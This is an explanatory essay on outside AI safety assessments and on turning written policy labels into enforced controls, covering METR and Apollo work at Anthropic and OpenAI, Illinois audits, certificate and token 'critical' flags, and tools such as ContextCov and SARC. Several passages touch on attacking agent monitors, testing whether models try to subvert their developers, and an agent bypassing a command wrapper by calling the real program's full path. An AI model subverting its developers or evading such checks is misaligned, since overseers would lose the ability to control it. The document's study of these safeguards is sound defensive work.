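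Redactions to an outside assessment can be extensive. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

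A reviewer's judgement can differ from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had trouble making that case.

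METR's work at Anthropic has involved both reading and testing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had an internal draft, five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions for an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report. In NIST's terms, that evidence came from examination and interviews. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested implemented controls directly, and Anthropic could not have learned the same thing by sending METR a description of its monitors.

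### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

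Transluce, one of the assessors, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act voluntarily, but agrees that the company hasn't kept Altman's promise.

The four assignments differ in how much testing they allow:

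| Assessor | What it can test | What it can only read or ask about |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model; OpenAI's monitors, in a second exercise agreed in preliminary form | Records from training and monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Training data, past interventions and behaviour that monitors flagged |
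| Transluce | A handful of models, partly with its own tools and evaluations | Selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Much of this work tests how models behave rather than whether a control would stop them. METR's planned monitor exercise comes closest to sending requests that a control should refuse. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research also plans to study whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Six staff will work on this question and three related ones over four months.

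Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around a developer's own safety claims, which assessors would try to verify or falsify. This is close to auditing a list of labels. A claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is specific enough that one confirmed attempt would refute it.

OpenAI's initial assessments focus on safeguards during training and internal use. That is a sensible starting point because the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned internal use, but it gives customers no new evidence about the filters and account checks that apply to the public.

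The publication terms also affect what outsiders can learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to verify this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, which could discourage the engineer from mentioning the monitor at all.

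Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and accepts no payment from OpenAI. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. People with the power to act on a serious fault in an internal model could therefore learn about it without the public finding out. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

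*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in security research and protects users from attackers. An assessor should still report the original failure along with the repair, because readers who learn only that the control now works can't tell how long it was failing.

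### Annual audits in Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could end these arrangements. Illinois will require audits by law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the threshold as $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

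The auditor has to assess the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for achieving it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law also requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the audit should cover the safeguards that developers promise in them. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists expertise in frontier-model safety and freedom from financial conflicts among the requirements for auditors.

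It is uncertain how much testing compliance audits will involve. If a developer's framework promises a filter against requests for help with weapons, an auditor could read the filter's specification, interview the engineers and conclude that the developer is in "substantial compliance". A more demanding auditor would send the filter several hundred forbidden requests, try to get around it and check whether it ran all year. Both could call their work a compliance audit, but only the second would have tested the filter.

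The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing and keeping the results. If the published summaries state which controls the auditor tested, how many requests it sent and how many got through, readers can apply the same arithmetic as for any other test. They would learn much less from a summary that reports only "substantial compliance", even if the audit was thorough.

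## Designs that reject or replace unread labels

Auditors can find an unread label only after someone has written it, and by then a company may have relied on it for months. A file format can prevent some of these failures by requiring software to reject any essential label it doesn't recognize. Operators can also generate labels from the running system's settings instead of typing them by hand.

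### Must-understand flags

A digital certificate is a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a website, person or program. The issuer can add extensions, such as a limit on what the key is for. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out RFC 5280, the internet standard for these certificates. Every extension has a true-or-false value called `critical`, which defaults to false. Software must reject a certificate that has a critical extension it doesn't recognise or can't process. It may ignore a non-critical extension it doesn't recognise, but it must process any it recognises.

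Suppose an issuer adds `risk_class: high` to an AI agent's certificate as a custom extension, and a company's server has no code to process it. If the extension is marked non-critical, the server may skip it and accept the agent. If it is marked critical, the server rejects the certificate, so the agent can't connect and an engineer has to find out why.

Signed JSON tokens have a similar rule. A program presents a token with a request, often to show who the user is. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, defines the signature format, also known as RFC 7515. The token's header can include a list called `crit`, which names the extra fields that the recipient must understand:

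```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "crit": ["risk_class"],
  "risk_class": "high"
}
```

A recipient with no code for `risk_class` handles this token as follows:

1. It decodes the header and finds the `crit` list.
2. It compares each name on the list with the extensions it supports.
3. It doesn't support `risk_class`, so it treats the token as invalid, even if the signature is genuine.

Without the `crit` line, the recipient must ignore `risk_class` and continue checking the signature. An attacker can't simply delete the line, because `crit` has to be in the signed part of the header.

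The list covers only header fields, so it doesn't protect a label in the body of the token. It also can't detect a missing label. The issuer isn't allowed to list a name that is absent from the header, so a token will pass if its issuer forgot `risk_class` altogether.

XACML, an older language for access rules, applies the same idea to a policy engine's decisions. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) lets the engine attach obligations and advice to a decision. The enforcement point may act on a permit only if it understands every attached obligation and can carry it out, but it may ignore advice.

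In XACML, a policy author can write a rule that reads a request's `risk_class` field and attaches an obligation such as `hold_for_review` when the value is "high". An enforcement point that has no code for `hold_for_review` must then block the action. The action can go ahead without a review if the author attaches the instruction as advice instead. Without a rule that reads the field, XACML doesn't reject a request just because `risk_class` is unfamiliar.

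| Format | Unknown label marked as binding | Unknown label without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Software rejects the certificate | Software may ignore the label |
| Signed JSON token | Software treats the token as invalid | Software must ignore the label |
| XACML decision | Enforcement point must not act on the permit | Enforcement point may ignore the advice |

Joshi and colleagues point out that Rego and Cedar have no built-in obligations. A Rego policy can return an extra field such as `hold_for_review: true`, but an application that reads only `allow` will miss it. XACML has obligations, but it doesn't track whether anyone completes one that takes time.

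### Recognising a label without acting on it

A must-understand flag guarantees at most that software recognises a label. For example, a certificate can contain a link to the issuer's description of its practices. If the extension containing the link is marked critical, software must be able to interpret the extension, but Cooper does not require it to do anything with the link.

The flag can also change how people interpret an extension. One standard extension lists the purposes of a certificate, such as identifying a server or signing code. Red Hat's *Standard X.509 v3 Certificate Extension Reference* says the list restricts the certificate to those purposes if the extension is marked critical, and is only advisory if it isn't. This is looser than RFC 5280's general rule that software must process any extension it recognises.

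Developers can satisfy the rule for tokens without using the label. Debian's *types.CritOption.md* documents a setting in a token library that marks a critical field as recognised. If a developer adds `risk_class` there, the library stops reporting an error. It doesn't process the field or reject a token that lacks it, and according to the documentation, developers must do both themselves. If a developer adds the setting only to get rid of the error, `risk_class` is an unread label again. *Interface CriticalHeaderParamsAware* (Dzhuvinov, 2015) documents a library with a similar gap. That library rejects a token with a critical field unless it processes the field itself or the developer has deferred the field to the application.

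Some software has failed to check the `crit` list, which makes `crit` itself an unread label. Mondoo's *GHSA-hm7r-c7qw-ghp6* reports that the library fast-jwt accepted tokens with critical fields it didn't understand. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59420* describes the same kind of vulnerability and warns that a gateway might reject a token that a service behind it accepts. An operator can test for this by sending each service a properly signed token with an invented critical field. Every service should reject the token.

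Designers need to include a must-understand flag in the first version of a format. If Microsoft added a `critical` list to Agent OS policies now, older engines would skip it along with every other field they don't support.

### Strict schemas and separate sections

A schema defines which fields a file may contain, and a strict schema rejects any others. OpenClaw's policy checker rejects unknown fields in this way, so it would catch a misspelled safeguard such as `require_human_aproval`. But a strict schema can't show that any program acts on a correctly spelled field. If the schema includes `human_oversight`, a file with that field will pass even if the company has no reviewers.

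A format can also separate binding labels from descriptive ones:

```
enforced:
  human_approval: required
  payment_limit: 500
informational:
  owner: payments-team
  risk_class: high
```

The engine would refuse to start if it found a name under `enforced` that it had no code for, but it would accept anything under `informational`. A misspelled safeguard would then stop the agent from running, while a team could still add a new contact field without upgrading the engine. Without the refusal to start, the heading `enforced` would itself be a particularly misleading unread label.

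How a format groups its fields also affects whether people fill them in. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM format that lists what a model's reply may and may not contain. Other fields give the policy's version, how the model should decline a request, and the error signal the software should raise after a violation.

In one test, six people with experience in law, security or AI reviewed 102 draft policies and reduced them to 80. In another, three legal experts wrote a new policy. Both groups largely overlooked the fields the researchers call metadata, and the legal experts left them empty. Those fields included the reply type and the error signal, which affect what the application does while running. The researchers suggest that software developers could fill them in later. Nine people are too few to show how common the problem is, but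 the result is a good reason to keep settings that control the software separate from version numbers.

### Labels generated from the running system

In the earlier example of an audited payments agent, `data_retention: 24h` was false because the deletion program used its own 30-day setting. If a script had copied that setting into the label, the label would have read `30d`, and a customer who needed deletion within a day would have known to object.

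A generated label needs enough context to prevent a new misunderstanding. The same agent's `supplier_records: read-only` rule was in audit-only mode, so a script that copied only the rule would have repeated the false impression. A better version would include the mode, the source and the time:

```
supplier_records:
  rule: read-only
  mode: audit-only
  read_from: gateway
  read_at: 2026-12-04T09:00Z
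```

Software can also generate a label that identifies a whole policy. AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, records a hash of its loaded rules for each decision. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes whenever someone edits the rules. An investigator can use it to tell which version of the rules applied to a disputed action. Repeating the decision exactly would also require the full request, which the prototype doesn't keep.

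One of Paul and Nandy's checks compares the hash of a chatbot's document collection with the hash from the last assessment. If the hashes differ, the check calls for a new assessment, even if the model hasn't changed.

Generated labels describe a system's settings, which may differ from its behaviour. The payments agent's email tool blocked outside addresses, but a script could get around the block. An operator still has to test for such routes, and could add the date and result of the latest test to the label. Some labels can't be generated from settings. The legal risk class of a hiring tool, for instance, depends on a judgement about its purpose.

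### Policy Cards

Several recent proposals try to connect written rules to working controls. They differ in how much of that connection exists, so the useful questions about each are what reads the file containing the rules and what happens if nothing reads it.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, October 2025) proposed a file of rules for each deployed agent. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, the resource and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. Other sections of the file cover duties, monitoring, performance targets and links to standards.

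Before deployment, a validator rejects cards that have unknown fields, have missing sections or expire before they start. A company can run the validator in its release pipeline so that an invalid card stops a release. Once the agent is running, a gateway or similar software has to apply the rules. Mavračić describes this step but leaves translating the rules into languages such as Rego and Cedar to future work. Under the proposal, agents could also read and follow their own cards, which would make the rules prompt-level instructions. If nothing reads the card after deployment, the agent runs as it would without one.

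The evaluation consists of sample cards that pass the validator, including one for a bank's payment agent and one for a medical triage assistant. This is reasonable evidence that the format can express rules from different fields, but the evaluation didn't measure whether any agent obeyed them. Policy Cards are a specification with a working validator, but the enforcement software has yet to be built.

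The bank card shows that a valid file can leave the handling of some payments undecided. Of the three rules the paper prints, one allows payments only up to 2,000, and the other two escalate or deny payments that show warning signs. A payment of 5,000 to a familiar recipient with good scores on every check matches none of them. The full card may cover this case, but the paper's description of the format includes no default action, so one gateway might allow the payment and another refuse it. A small payment with a location mismatch can match both the rule to allow and the rule to escalate.

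The validator also requires every card to cite at least one item each from NIST's framework, an ISO standard and the EU AI Act. Since every valid card has these citations, a buyer can learn almost nothing from seeing them.

### Turning instruction files into checks

Software developers often write instructions for coding agents in a file called `AGENTS.md`, such as "Use pnpm, not npm" (two programs for installing JavaScript packages). Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, notes that more than 60,000 public projects have such files. The agent receives the text only as part of its prompt. Sharma built a system, ContextCov, that converts the instructions into programs:

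1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete statement and sorts it by type.
3. A coding model writes a check for the rule, which developers can read, edit or disable.
4. While the agent works, the checks examine its commands and code and report violations.

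The type of rule determines how strongly ContextCov enforces it. ContextCov blocks forbidden commands by running a wrapper program in place of the real one. It reports violations of rules about coding style or project structure so that the agent can correct them. Rules that need judgement, such as a ban on using another component's stored data, go to a language model that only issues warnings.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in 12 Python projects. The bugs were older than the fashion for instruction files, so a language model wrote new ones from each project's documentation and settings. ContextCov turned these into 788 checks, of which 93 relied on a model's judgement. The same coding agent then attempted every task in three ways:

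| Method | Final code with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instructions plus criticism from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased towards ContextCov, because Sharma scored all three methods with ContextCov's own checks, and only the ContextCov agent received feedback from those checks and a chance to fix what they found. The checks also make mistakes. People reviewed 384 violations the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be real.

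The bug-fixing results are fairer, since they come from the benchmark's own tests. With ContextCov, the agent fixed 22 bugs that it missed with instructions alone, and missed 9 that it fixed with instructions alone. The difference is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.031), but wouldn't be after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons. The results are good evidence that the checks didn't harm the agent's main work, and weaker evidence that they improved it.

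ContextCov has been built, but it doesn't fully enforce every rule. Even with its feedback, 35 of the 300 tasks ended with a violation, all in the code itself rather than in commands or structure. A company could close that gap by refusing to merge code that fails a check. An agent could also bypass a command wrapper by calling the real program by its full path. Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes and leaves malicious behaviour to sandboxes.

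### Matching rules to enforcement points

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) addresses rules that have no assigned place in the running system. It requires each rule to state its source, type, condition and response, where it is checked, and a setting such as a threshold. Besanson calls a rule that lacks any of these "a comment". A bare `risk_class: high` would fail this test because it has no condition or response.

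The type of rule determines where the system checks it:

| Type of rule | When the system checks it | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: never allowed | Before the action, or during it if results arrive gradually | Block or abort |
| Soft: allowed at a cost | During or after the action | Log it or slow the agent down |
| Escalation: needs a person | Before the action, or after it if the rule depends on the result | Suspend the agent and wait for a ruling |

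An escalation rule must also state how long the action remains reversible. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses.

Besanson uses a small calculation to explain why hard rules need a gate rather than a penalty. Suppose an agent picks whichever action has the higher expected reward, and a safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns G, but with probability ε it breaks the rule and costs a penalty M instead. The agent prefers the risky action when

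```
(1 − ε)G − εM > 0,   which means   ε < G / (G + M)
```

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 9,900, the agent takes the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below 1%. A larger penalty lowers that limit, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A gate that recognises the action blocks it regardless of the gain.

Besanson also built a checker that compares a SARC specification with the record of an agent's run. For every recorded action, it checks whether the system evaluated each applicable rule at a suitable point and gave the specified response. It can therefore find unread rules without access to the model, but it misses any action that bypassed the system and left no record.

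For the rest of the evaluation, Besanson simulated an invented purchasing task 50 times with different random seeds and compared SARC with four alternatives: later audits, output filters, workflow rules and policy-as-code alone. SARC allowed no violations of hard rules, but this was guaranteed because the simulation assumed that its checks always ran and always gave the right answer. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations rose with the error rate, which is closer to what an operator should expect.

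SARC also reduced breaches of soft limits by 89.5% compared with policy-as-code alone, because it slowed the agent down. Besanson credits the slowdown rather than SARC as a whole, and an operator could add it to another policy engine. Nobody has yet reported a trial of SARC in a real deployment. Besanson lists one as future work, along with connecting SARC to a common agent framework.

### Turning legal standards into tests

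Governance-as-Code, the set of 43 automated checks that matched an expert audit of two AI systems, runs in a company's software release pipeline. Policy engine rules read the system's records and test results, and a failed check can hold up a release. If a team changes the system without using the pipeline, the pre-release checks don't run.

The EU AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no number. Paul and Nandy calculate one from three figures that the company must record and justify:

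```
required pass rate = max(minimum, claimed rate − tolerated drop)
```

If a company's documentation claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, and the company tolerates a drop of 3 points, the system must resist at least 92%. If the standard also sets a minimum of 90%, a company that claimed only 80% would still have to reach 90%. The formula makes the standard testable and lets an outsider dispute the figures. However, a company can make the test easier by claiming less, since a claim of 93% instead of 95% lowers the threshold from 92% to 90%.

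One design replaces a label such as `human_oversight: required` with one of three procedures, depending on the action. The system waits for approval before an irreversible action, sends moderate, reversible actions for review within a set time, and lets people check a sample of the rest. An auditor can test whether the system follows each procedure, which the original label didn't allow because it could mean any of the three.

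Paul and Nandy take the legal risk class as given, because assigning it is a legal judgement. In their tests, the class doesn't seem to have determined which checks ran. They classed the marketing generator as limited-risk, yet three of its four reported problems fall under articles that apply only to high-risk systems. These three may be real weaknesses, but they didn't breach those articles. A company that wants the risk class to have an effect would need a rule that selects checks based on it.

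Paul and Nandy wrote the checks for the original August 2026 deadline. A company can still use them to prepare for the postponed duties. For the chatbot, the checks take about 45 minutes per release.

### What stricter designs cost

Strict rules can break communication between old and new software. Cooper warns that critical extensions may prevent people from using a certificate outside the group that invented the extensions, and for a similar reason Jones advises introducing new token fields sparingly. Suppose a company marks `risk_class` as critical in the tokens for 200 services, 12 of which run old software. Those 12 will reject every token until someone upgrades their software. The company can avoid this by upgrading every service before adding the mark, but the designers of a public standard can't, because they don't control who uses old software.

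Denying by default can also block legitimate work, and engineers under pressure may then turn the check off. A trial in audit-only mode can catch this problem before enforcement begins.

Some rules are too vague to turn into a program. Sharma gives the example "Ensure a clean architecture", which developers would interpret differently. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so given "Use pnpm", it blocks three competing programs everywhere, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that such false alarms will push developers to write clearer rules. Developers could also delete the rule, which would leave the agent without even the written advice.

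An operator can replace a vague rule with something measurable, but the replacement will cover less. To test a chatbot's advice for bias, Paul and Nandy measure eight features of the text, such as how cautious it sounds, and compare them across groups of users. They acknowledge that this method will miss biases that don't affect those features.

Strict formats can also exclude useful information. If a schema has no place for an owner's phone number or a known limitation, a team may leave it out rather than wait for a new version. If every label had to have a control, a company that uses risk classes only to plan reviews would have to remove them from its inventory. MCP's maintainers ask what a client would do differently because of a proposed label. That is a good test for a binding label but too narrow for one meant to inform people.

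### When to mark a label as informational

An "informational only" mark is better than a strict rule when the operator has no means of enforcement. The payments agent's `training_use: prohibited` label depends on a supplier's conduct, so the company can cite the contract but can't build a gate. The publisher of an open-weight model likewise can't block the uses it lists as unsuitable. The mark also suits labels that help people find or plan things, and controls that a company has scheduled but not yet built.

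Token headers already have fields of this kind, `typ` and `cty`, which describe the type of content. Jones states that token software ignores them and leaves any processing to the application. A developer who reads this knows not to expect the token library to act on them.

The mark should be next to the value, because people copy single entries into slides and questionnaires:

```
risk_class:
  value: high
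  effect: informational
  used_for: choosing systems for annual review
```

A company shouldn't use the mark to avoid building a control that it has promised. If its contracts state that a person approves every payment, marking `human_approval` as informational would make the file accurate, but the company would still have to build the approval step or renegotiate the contracts.
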